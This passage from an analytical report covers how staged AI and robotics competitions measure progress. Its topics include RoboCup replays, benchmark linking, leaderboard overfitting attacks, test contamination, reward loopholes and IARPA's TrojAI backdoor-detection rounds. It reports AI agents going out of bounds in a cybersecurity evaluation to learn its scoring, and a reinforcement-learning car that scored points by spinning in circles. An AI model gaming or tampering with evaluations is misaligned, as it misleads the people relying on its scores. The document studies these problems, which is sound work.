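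A prize gives teams a reason to keep their methods secret until the contest is over. DARPA addressed this in the AI Cyber Challenge by requiring finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four of the seven systems were available on the day DARPA announced the winner. The releases help people who want to use or study the systems, but they came too late for entrants to build on each other's work in the contest, and there was no next edition. LAGR's teams could use each other's code while the programme was running, and RoboCup's teams can do so the following year.

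DARPA sometimes combined the two approaches. After two phases with fixed pass marks, it planned to cut Learning Locomotion from six teams to three. The Robotics Challenge combined a large final prize with funding and robots for teams that did well earlier. DARPA never ran the same problem both ways, so there is no direct evidence about which produces faster progress. LAGR suggests that teams don't need the threat of elimination to go well beyond a pass mark. Its teams only had to beat the baseline by 10%, but the fastest more than doubled the baseline's speed, perhaps because every team could see the others' results each month.

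## How can progress be measured when the task keeps changing?

Making a task harder helps prevent saturation, but then this year's scores are not directly comparable with last year's. For example, RoboCup@Home's scores fell after large rule changes, even though the robots may have been getting better.

The simplest remedy is a **stable period**, a run of editions over a few years in which the organiser keeps the task the same so that people can compare results. RoboCup's two-dimensional soccer simulation league has had two such periods, and researchers have used them to measure how much its teams improved.

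### Bringing old teams back

Most robot leagues cannot replay old matches, because the machines wear out and manufacturers stop making them. In the simulation league, a team is only a program. *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues* (Akiyama, Dorer and Lau, 2015) reports that every team must release a runnable copy after the tournament as a condition of taking part. A team from 2010 can therefore play one from 2015 if both work with the same version of the league's simulator, the Soccer Server.

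In the league's early years such a match would not have been fair, because the organisers kept changing the simulator. They added goalkeepers and the offside rule in 1998, players with different physical abilities in 2001 and tackling in 2002. They then left the simulator unchanged from 2003 to 2007. Between 2008 and 2010 they made more changes, including a limit on each player's total stamina and an option to foul on purpose, before freezing it again.

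Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt studied the second stable period in *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*. They ran the four semi-finalists from each year between 2010 and 2015, 24 programs in all, on a single version of the server. Every team played every other team at least 50 times. With additional tests, this came to more than 17,000 matches, or about 120 days of simulated soccer.

The table shows how each year's four teams did, on average, against the teams from all the other years:

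| Year | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Matches won | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.145 | 2.675 | 21.2% | 62.5% |
| 2011 | 1.437 | 1.749 | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| 2012 | 1.574 | 1.716 | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| 2013 | 1.645 | 1.690 | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| 2014 | 2.038 | 1.031 | 55.9% | 22.0% |
| 2015 | 2.076 | 1.055 | 56.8% | 23.7% |

From 2010 to 2014, goals scored rose by a factor of 1.78 and goals conceded fell by a factor of 2.59. Differences between any two years were statistically significant if the years were at least two apart. The averages for these 24 programs are very precise because they played so many matches, but only four teams represent each year.

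### Why did progress slow down?

The league had improved much faster in the first stable period. Between 2003 and 2007, also a four-year span, goals scored rose by a factor of 3.27 and goals conceded fell by a factor of 8.56.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the later period, because the 2007 teams played only older teams, while the 2014 teams also had to play those from 2015. This can't explain much of the gap, because the 2015 teams also played only older opponents, and their factors relative to 2010 are just 1.81 and 2.54, after five years instead of four.

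Gabel and colleagues also measured the share of points each year's teams won in matches against the previous year's teams. A share of 50% would mean no progress. The shares were 74%, 84%, 73% and 58% in the first period, and 66%, 56%, 56%, 66% and, for 2015, 50.3% in the second. Over 800 matches, the 2014 and 2015 teams both averaged 1.24 goals.

One flat year doesn't prove that the league had run out of improvements. The change in average scores from 2012 to 2013 was not statistically significant either, but the next year brought one of the period's largest gains. Gabel and colleagues think progress was slower in the second period because teams were already fairly good when it began. Shared base code may have contributed, since it let a newcomer in 2010 start from a working team.

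Success also became more concentrated. Gabel and colleagues added up the points that each institution's semi-finalists won in the replays. The top two institutions took 49.8% of the points in the first period and 68.1% in the second, when they were the institutions behind WrightEagle and HELIOS. The share of the top four rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. These totals partly reflect how often a team reached the semi-finals, which WrightEagle and HELIOS did every year. But the number of institutions that produced a semi-finalist also fell, from ten in the five years of the first period to eight in the six years of the second.

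### Were teams only learning to beat the champions?

When the same few teams keep winning, other teams have a reason to prepare specifically for them. Teams could then get better at beating last year's champion without getting better at soccer. Gabel and colleagues reasoned that if this were happening, very old programs should start to do better again, because teams would no longer be preparing for them.

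Gabel and colleagues first measured how each program did against the other semi-finalists of its own year, then against those of each later year. With minor exceptions, programs lost an average of 10–20% of their strength per year. After three years, a program won only about 60% as many points as it had against its contemporaries. A program from Brainstormers, the strongest team of the first period, also declined slightly each year, even though the team no longer competed. The researchers therefore found no sign of specialisation.

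This is good evidence that the newer teams were better in general at the league's version of soccer. But the test could not detect tricks that exploit the simulator itself, because those would work against both old and new opponents.

### Does the better team win?

Gabel and colleagues judged each year by its semi-finalists, so a lucky result in the original tournament could distort their measure. They checked for this by having the teams placed first to fourth play those placed fifth to eighth. The higher-placed teams won 89.1% of the points, which suggests that the tournaments had usually picked strong teams.

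Gabel and colleagues also replayed each final 100 times. The 2010 champion, HELIOS, won only 19 replays against WrightEagle and lost 67. They write that the stronger team won every final after 2010, but this is doubtful for 2012, when HELIOS won 40 replays and lost 36, a difference that could easily be chance.

In *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014) studied how much the tournament's format matters. For both 2012 and 2013, they had each of the 28 pairs among the top eight teams play about 1,000 games. These roughly 28,000 games per year gave a reliable ranking to compare with the official one. They then added up how many places each team had moved between the two rankings. Identical rankings would total 0, and a random order would average 21.

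The total was 12 in both years, more than halfway from a perfect match to a random order. The two best teams took the top two places both times, though in the wrong order in 2012. Most of the errors were further down the ranking. In 2012 the third-best team, Yushan, finished seventh, and in 2013 the weakest of the eight, Axiom, finished fourth.

Axiom therefore became one of the four teams that represented 2013 in the study by Gabel and colleagues, and it finished last among the 24 teams. A stronger semi-finalist would have made 2013 look better, but including Yushan would also have made 2012 look better, so it is unclear how the two errors affect the comparison between those years.

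Some of the errors were bad luck, and some came from how the teams matched up. In the 2013 replays, Yushan won more games than it lost against Oxsy, Oxsy did the same against Cyrus, and Cyrus did the same against Yushan. No ranking can be right about all three pairs, and the result of a knockout depends on who meets whom.

The league used 20 games to rank the top eight teams in 2012 and 16 in 2013. Most of the 2013 games followed a double-elimination format, in which a team that loses twice can no longer win the tournament. Budden and colleagues proposed that all eight teams play each other once, followed by four games between neighbours in the ranking, including a final. This takes 32 games, which still fit into a day or two.

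They estimated that the new format would have reduced the total from 12 to 4 in 2012 and to 6 in 2013. That estimate is somewhat generous because they used averages from the replays for games that were never played. Their better evidence comes from 10,000 random tournaments for each format, with every result drawn at random from the replays. The new format came closest to the reliable ranking, and the 2013 format did worst. In a second paper, *Simulation leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014) report that the league adopted the proposal for 2014 and that the total was 4 that year.

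### Long freezes and bold changes

Gabel and colleagues advise the league to keep freezing the simulator for several years at a time. But they also suggest a "really bold, yet useful extension", such as letting the ball leave the ground. Every team would have to adapt, which might help new teams catch up. The next stable period would start from a lower level of play, leaving more room for improvement.

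The case for freezing the task is strong, since nobody could have made these measurements otherwise. Making a few large changes also interrupts the record less often than making small ones every year. It is less clear that a large change would speed up progress. The organisers changed the simulator three years running before the second stable period, yet teams improved more slowly in that period than in the first. Perhaps those changes were too small, but experienced teams may also adapt fastest to a large change, as B-Human did when it won the 2026 title on a new robot.

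### Keeping something the same

An organiser who cannot keep the whole task fixed can use an **anchor**, a task or old entry that stays the same across editions so that results can be compared on one scale. DARPA's baseline code served this purpose in LAGR.

An old entry stops being useful once every new entrant beats it easily, so the organiser has to replace it from time to time. The old entry and its replacement should both run in at least one edition so that earlier and later results can be compared. The organiser also needs the right to keep and run the old entry. If an entry is an AI model available only through a company's website, nobody outside the company can run it again after the company withdraws it.

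AI companies can compare many generations of models using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI has published its record of this loss back to GPT-3.5, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's in response. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

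METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. Because the scale is human working time, METR can add harder tasks without starting a new scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR did so in November 2026, adding open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

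Equal steps on a fixed scale aren't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise in time horizons could mean that models are improving faster, or just that they have reached an easy stretch of the scale.

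### Linking different tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. But if enough models have each taken several tests, statistical methods can link the tests. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula for the score of a model on a benchmark:

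score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability increases, the score rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. A steep slope separates models well over a narrow range of capability.

As a simple example, suppose that three entrants took part in two editions of a contest:

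| Entrant | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | absent |
| Green | 73% | 50% |
| Blue | absent | 73% |

If both tests have a slope of 1 and the first test's difficulty is set at 0, Red's score of 50% means a capability of 0. Green's 73% on the first test means a capability of 1. Green scored 50% on the second test, so that test has a difficulty of 1. Blue's 73% on the second test then means a capability of 2. Although Red and Blue never took the same test, the formula predicts that Blue would have scored 88% on the first one.

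The comparison depends on Green. If Green happened to underperform at the second edition and scored 40%, the second test would look harder, and Blue's estimated capability would rise from 2 to 2.4 with no change in Blue's score. Linking the two tests in practice therefore requires many entrants who have taken both, especially since the slopes are also unknown.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the actual scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

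On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units per year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, but their method for detecting such changes is not very reliable. On artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### What the link assumes

The trend is a result, because the formula does not assume that models improve steadily over time or with more computing power. The formula does assume that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and defend it as a useful simplification. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained on average 81% of the variation between models. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves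 images.

The link also requires a score to mean the same thing regardless of when and how the model was tested. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways. If some models had been trained on a benchmark's questions, the formula would count their high scores as capability.

Tests that are far too easy or too hard provide little information, because nearly all scores are close to 100% or 0%. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a later version that includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It also reports a margin of uncertainty for each model except the two that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

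Two scales built by the same method can be incompatible if they don't overlap enough. Anthropic adapted the method and added many internal benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

A staged competition usually has far fewer entrants than Ho and colleagues had models. RoboCup@Home's finalists, about five a year, would be too few to link the old and new tests reliably unless organisers also ran many old programs on the new tests. But organisers can arrange that overlap in advance, whereas Ho and colleagues had to use existing scores.

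A harder problem is that relaxations often require new skills. When the Standard Platform League made both goals yellow in 2012, a 2011 program that relied on the goals' colours would have got lost, however well it played otherwise. Its result on the new field would have shown that it depended on a simplification, but not how much harder the new game was for a team that had prepared for it. METR's new tasks may raise a similar difficulty. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. If designing an evaluation takes a different ability from writing code, a single number can't measure progress in both.

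## When do entrants fit the test instead of the problem?

Even if a task never changes, a rising score may only mean that entrants have learned things about the test that are useless outside it. Entrants may score so many attempts on one test set that they work out its answers. They may rely on an artificial condition in the test, or on a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. An AI system may also interfere with the scoring. These problems need different remedies, since new test questions won't fix a bad scoring rule.

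### How a leaderboard gives away answers

Kaggle hides the correct answers to its test questions, but entrants can learn about those answers from their scores. Kaggle therefore splits each test set in two. The public part produces the scores entrants see during the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how an entrant could raise a public score without studying the problem. Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the entrant submits many lists of random answers. Each list gets about half of them right, but some get slightly more by luck, and the leaderboard shows which. The entrant keeps those lists and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them give. Combining the lists adds up their small advantages, while their errors largely cancel out. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would bring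 the public score to about 61%. The final list would still get only half of the private questions right.

Kaggle mainly limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. At five entries a day, collecting 1,000 scores would take more than six months, so the limit slows the attack without preventing it.

Under Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The entrant then learns almost nothing from most random lists, because a slightly lucky list looks the same as an unlucky one. Each success also raises the score that the next list has to beat.

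With k entries and n test questions, the attack can cause an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's worst error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 entries to 10,000 makes the first expression ten times as large but the second only about 26% larger. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly (log k / n)^(1/2), so a method somewhat better than the Ladder may be possible.

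The margin is hard to choose in advance, so the Ladder also has a version that sets it from the statistical noise in the scores. In a test on 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, this version hardly changed the ranking. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one entrant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw in the method that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder therefore suits a contest with thousands of cheap test questions better than one with a few dozen expensive ones. Small test sets also become unreliable fastest with repeated use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage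 Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

### How often did it happen?

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) looked for this kind of overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Entrants saw only their public scores during a contest, so a public score well above the private one would suggest overfitting. The study found very little. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

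Most of the exceptions had another likely cause. In a contest on brain recordings, the organisers did not split the data at random, so the public and private parts differed systematically. Another contest had only 400 public and 100 private questions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, likewise found that public and private scores generally moved together, though with considerable variance.

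These results may make leaderboards in general look more reliable than they are. Kaggle's entrants had little to gain from attacking the public scores, because the private scores decided the winner. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, which is that people who only check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder to themselves.

Benchmarks often have no private test data, so checking whether models have been fitted to the test takes more work. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet pictures,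 but their ranking hardly changed.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. The best model fell by 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell by 12.5. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them on the old pictures for longest. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder, and they could restore the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest new pictures.

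Reusing the test set had done little to mislead people about which models were better, but the scores depended on small details of how people had picked the pictures. An organiser who replaces a test set should run some old entries on the new one, even if the procedure for making it has stayed the same.

### Models that have already seen the questions

Language models train on much of the internet, which may include the test questions. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the test files, blog posts with worked solutions, and developers who add test questions on purpose. Filters that look for matching text can miss paraphrases. The Ladder doesn't prevent contamination, because the model learns the answers without any feedback from a leaderboard.

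*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to measure how leaked test questions affect models' scores and rankings. The researchers first trained 74 models under known conditions, most of them with leaked test questions, to find out how much contamination their method could detect. They then examined 47 public models and found that contamination had raised scores by similar amounts for most models and had rarely changed their order. This is reassuring for a contest that only ranks its entrants, but less so for one meant to show whether a model is safe enough to use.

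*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an AI agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts. The agent's predecessor never did this. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

In February 2026 OpenAI advised people to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability it had published in 2024, partly because of increasing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model might need to know some of the tests in advance to score much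 above 84%, and a new record could be a sign of contamination.

A company can also get an inflated score without any leak, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, chance would make the top scorer look better than it was.

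Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the effect of hidden selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that 27 versions count as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they are. On another leaderboard, it found that the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing in 391 of 394 neighbouring pairs, even without any hidden selection. Contamination may leave the broad order of models intact, but a one-place lead is usually weak evidence that one model is better, even before any contamination.

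### A car that scored by spinning

In the first AI Driving Olympics, a car could appear to travel a long way by going in circles as fast as possible, even without leaked answers. The organisers wanted to reward distance driven along the road, but Zilly and colleagues explain that the measure at first counted only the car's speed and ignored its progress down the lane.

*Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (Daniele, 2023) reports that reinforcement learning produced this entry. The method favours whatever behaviour raises the score, so it can find a loophole that nobody was looking for.

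The same contest also shows what happens when entrants depend on an artificial condition, in this case a simulator. These are the distances, in tiles of road, that the five finalists covered in the simulator and in five runs on real cars:

| Finalist | Simulator | Real cars, five runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | 18.6 | 18 |
| SAIC Moscow | 18.6 | 7 |
| Team JetBrains | 18.6 | 4 |
| Jon Plante | 16.7 | 9 |
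| Vincent Mai | 14.9 | 9 |

Three finalists tied for first place in the simulator, but on the real cars one of them won and the other two came last. Five short runs are not much evidence, but a second comparison is stronger. Since 2016 the organisers had had a program that could follow a lane on the real cars. It did badly in the simulator, so the qualifying round would probably have eliminated it.

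Daniele mainly blames the simulator's simplified physics and the lack of clear instructions for randomly varying its settings. Varying them makes programs less dependent on any one setting. The simulator could also generate random maps, but the organisers scored every entry on a single map.

People find loopholes too. *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) describes a grasping and manipulation contest whose winners stuck foam cubes to all the objects so that an imprecise robot could handle them. In the Amazon Picking Challenge, robots could lift the vast majority of items by suction, so the contest mostly tested object recognition.

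The foam trick is worse than the suction trick. Suction also works in a real warehouse, so the teams may have found a good answer to Amazon's problem, even if it disappointed researchers who wanted better robot hands. The foam trick is impractical in a factory because someone would have to stick foam to every object.

New test cases would not have exposed the foam or the spinning, because foam sticks to new objects too and the car could spin just as well on a road it had never seen. Replaying old soccer programs also could not expose tricks that exploit the simulator, and some backdoor detectors have overfitted to artificial features of their test models. An organiser has to watch what the entrants do or test them under real conditions to catch such tricks.

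### Interference with the scoring

An entrant that can find out how the scoring works, or change it, may not need to solve the task. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents that had gone out of bounds during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would be scored. The organiser has to keep the scoring system out of the entrants' reach and check afterwards that nobody has tampered with it, because neither new questions nor a better scoring rule would solve this problem.

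### Do surprises help?

A simple precaution is to test entrants in a place they have never seen. RoboCup@Home and LAGR both did this, though LAGR's courses often had familiar types of terrain.

Organisers can go further and change the task. At the World Robot Summit in 2018, robots from 16 teams had to assemble a belt drive, a unit in which a motor turns a pulley through a rubber belt. For the last task, the organisers replaced some of the parts. Teams received the specifications a day ahead and the parts two hours ahead. They could choose among four levels of difficulty, and the hardest used a chain instead of the belt.

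The teams earned more points on this surprise task than on the ordinary assembly, even though the eight that answered a survey question about preparation had spent an average of only 4.9% of their effort on it. Three of the eight, including FA.COM, had spent none. This is probably because each robot also had to build the original belt drive during the same trial, and the teams had practised that the day before. FA.COM's robot was the only one to complete it, after 50 minutes and seven restarts. The easier levels also contained few new parts.

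The total is therefore a poor measure of how well the robots coped with anything new. The organisers could have fixed this by scoring the new parts separately. The surprise task may have measured something different, since Cambridge Robotics came seventh overall but second on that task. But each team had only one attempt, so that second place may have been luck.

People also did much of the adapting. Many teams taught their robots new movements on the day, and the winners, SDU Robotics, had brought 3D printers to make new gripper fingers. That was fair in a contest about setting up a factory robot in less than a day. But if a contest is about what an AI system can do by itself, the organiser should not let developers change the system after revealing the task.

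### Playing with strangers

RoboCup's Standard Platform League tried another kind of surprise from 2013 to 2015. In its drop-in games, each team contributed one robot and the organisers combined these into mixed teams, so a robot could no longer rely on teammates that ran the same program.

Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, compared the results with the main tournament. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking in both, and 0 would mean no relationship:

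| Year | Teams | Drop-in games | Correlation with main ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2014 | 23 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 2015 | 27 | 19 | 0.36 |

The low figures for 2014 and 2015 suggest that success in the main tournament depended partly on playing with familiar teammates. UNSW Australia, the 2015 champion, came ninth in the drop-in games.

But an unreliable ranking would also produce a low correlation. Each robot was scheduled to play only six to eight games. Organisers of a simulated league, who could run far more, found that goal differences stabilised only after about half of all possible team pairings had been played. Goals also depend on the whole team, so the league had human judges score each robot's teamwork. Some judges had very little time to learn the criteria, and many were unsure when to award bonuses and penalties.

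Some real skill was involved, since four of the top five teams in 2014 were in the top five again in 2015. However, all four had also played drop-in games at the German Open in both years, so they may have become good at this particular test.

Teams seem to have adapted to the test in other ways too. In 2014 some avoided playing in goal because they thought the judges would give a goalkeeper fewer points. After the scoring changed, more robots played in goal. Many teams also had their robots ignore or filter messages from teammates, which were often wrong.

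In 2015 the five best robots from the drop-in contest played together against UNSW Australia and lost 5–0, and several of them went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots' programmers may have designed them not to count on teammates, and that the robots could not adjust to more capable ones. If so, a contest meant to discourage reliance on familiar teammates had produced robots that depended on their teammates being weak.

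### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The surest way to keep answers from leaking is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest held in 2023, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet worked out. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

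Testing on recent material is a weaker safeguard than testing on future material. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone does not guarantee a clean test, presumably because new texts can repeat old ones.

Forecasting contests test entrants on future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared teams of people and bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

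Leaked answers cannot explain this change. The professionals also provide a baseline, because they answer the same new questions as the bots each time. The comparison is still imperfect because some question sets may leave less room for a large gap, and a bot might do well by copying published forecasts.

The approach also depends on an event that settles the question, such as an election or a protein experiment, but no scheduled event will show whether a model contains a backdoor.

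### Are competitions the best standard?

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should rely much more on contests and less on fixed benchmarks. A traditional test draws its questions from the same source as the training data, but people expect generative AI to also handle tasks unlike any in its training data. A fair test therefore has to be new to the model, and nobody can be sure a question is new once it is online.

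They propose treating any test as leaked once somebody shares it online or sends it over a network. A published benchmark then cannot be both repeatable and trustworthy, and they would give up repeatability. In a contest, thousands of entrants can face a new task at the same time, before it can leak. The organiser can run the entrants' programs on computers without internet access, and the many rivals will quickly notice if something is wrong.

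This is a good argument for testing everyone at once on new material, but a less convincing one for treating contests as the best standard. Most of the authors worked at Kaggle, which runs contests, and the paper gives no figures showing that contests leak less than carefully guarded private benchmarks.

Several of their own examples are contests whose data leaked the answers. In one, the organisers had hidden artificial signals in radio telescope recordings. They processed the files in order of the correct answer, so the time stamps revealed it. They had also computed the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real ones, leaving a tiny difference that entrants could detect. Anyone who plants artificial examples in a test risks leaving similar clues.

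Many of the strongest AI models run only on their owners' computers. An organiser cannot isolate these models and has to send the questions to the company, so under Sculley and colleagues' rule the questions count as leaked after one use. The same researchers suggest an industry-wide agreement not to collect or train on test data, but organisers would have to trust companies to keep it.

Their proposal also does not fix a loose metric, because a new task with a bad scoring rule still rewards the wrong behaviour. In the driving contest, which tested entrants in parallel and had a public leaderboard, a spinning car still earned a high score.

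Giving up repeatability is a particular problem for a staged competition, which needs to compare results from different years. Questions reused each year for that comparison would have time to leak, so it is safer to score old entries on the new questions.

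## What happened when backdoor detection was run in rounds?

TrojAI is the closest existing example of a staged competition on an AI safety problem. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Over more than two dozen rounds, research teams built programs to distinguish AI models with backdoors from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. The organisers and contestants wrote it together, so much of its information about the detection methods comes from the people who invented them.

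An entrant's program received a trained model and had to return the probability that it contained a backdoor. The program did not get the model's training data, because IARPA was worried about organisations that buy or download models. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. For example, a model that reads traffic signs might work perfectly until it sees a stop sign with a particular sticker. The buyer doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like.

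### How the test worked

IARPA paid four groups to compete. They were led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Most groups included university teams, some of which sent in their own entries. NIST ran the tests and, with its partners, built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of which had backdoors.

In a typical round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own computers and used it for a public leaderboard, to which a team could submit roughly every 12 hours. NIST used the third set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had learned about the test set from repeated submissions.

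Teams submitted programs instead of answers. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine, and NIST ran the container on a virtual machine with no network connection. NIST didn't give teams the test models because it wanted detectors that worked automatically, and teams could have inspected the models by hand. This made more work for the teams because research software usually runs with its author watching, and theirs had to run unattended.

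The original score was cross-entropy. For a single model it is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in the earlier rounds was half of that, 0.345. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a detector that gives 99% to the wrong answer scores 4.6 on that model. One Indiana University entry in the August 2020 round was clearly better than chance at ranking the models, but its average cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than always answering 50%. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, but they spent a lot of time on these adjustments that they could have spent improving their detectors.

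The organisers later made ROC-AUC the main measure. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors were no longer penalised for poorly calibrated probabilities. But someone checking a single model also needs to know what score should count as suspicious, and ROC-AUC does not measure how well a detector's threshold is set.

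Another artificial condition was that about half the models were backdoored throughout. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI's test sets, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, about one in 12 of its alarms would be correct.

### What changed from round to round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each kind of round. The figures for March and August 2024 are averages over a team's best few entries. The last column applies the early target of 0.345 to every round.

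| Round | Models to inspect | What was new | Example models supplied | Best ROC-AUC | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | image classifiers | two triggers in some models by the last round | 1,000–1,104 | 0.91–0.93 | yes |
| March 2021 | classifiers of positive and negative text | text instead of images | 1,656 | 0.95 | yes |
| April 2021 | the same | far fewer examples | 48 | 0.94 | yes |
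| May 2021 | programs that find names in text | new text task | 192 | 0.92 | yes |
| September 2021, August 2023 | question answering | new text task | 120 each | 0.92, 0.99 | yes |
| January 2022 | all three text tasks | tasks mixed in one round | 210 | 0.92 | yes |
| August 2022 | object detectors | several objects in a picture | 144 | 0.96 | yes |
| September 2022 | image classifiers | fewer examples than in 2021 | 288 | 0.99 | yes |
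| December 2022, November 2023 | malware detectors for PDF files and Android apps | security software | 120 each | 0.99, 1.00 | yes |
| February 2023 | object detectors | more designs and datasets | 121 | 0.93 | yes |
| July 2023 to October 2024 (four rounds) | simulated agents | actions instead of labels | 48–238 | 0.98–1.00 | yes |
| February and March 2024 | detectors of hostile network traffic | new security task | 48, 384 | 0.72, 0.81 | no |
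| April 2024 | large language models | free text as output | 12 | 1.00 | yes |
| August 2024 | malware detectors for Windows programs | new security task | 120 | 0.72 | no |
| October 2024 | large language models | 136 test models instead of 12 | 11 | below 0.6 | no |
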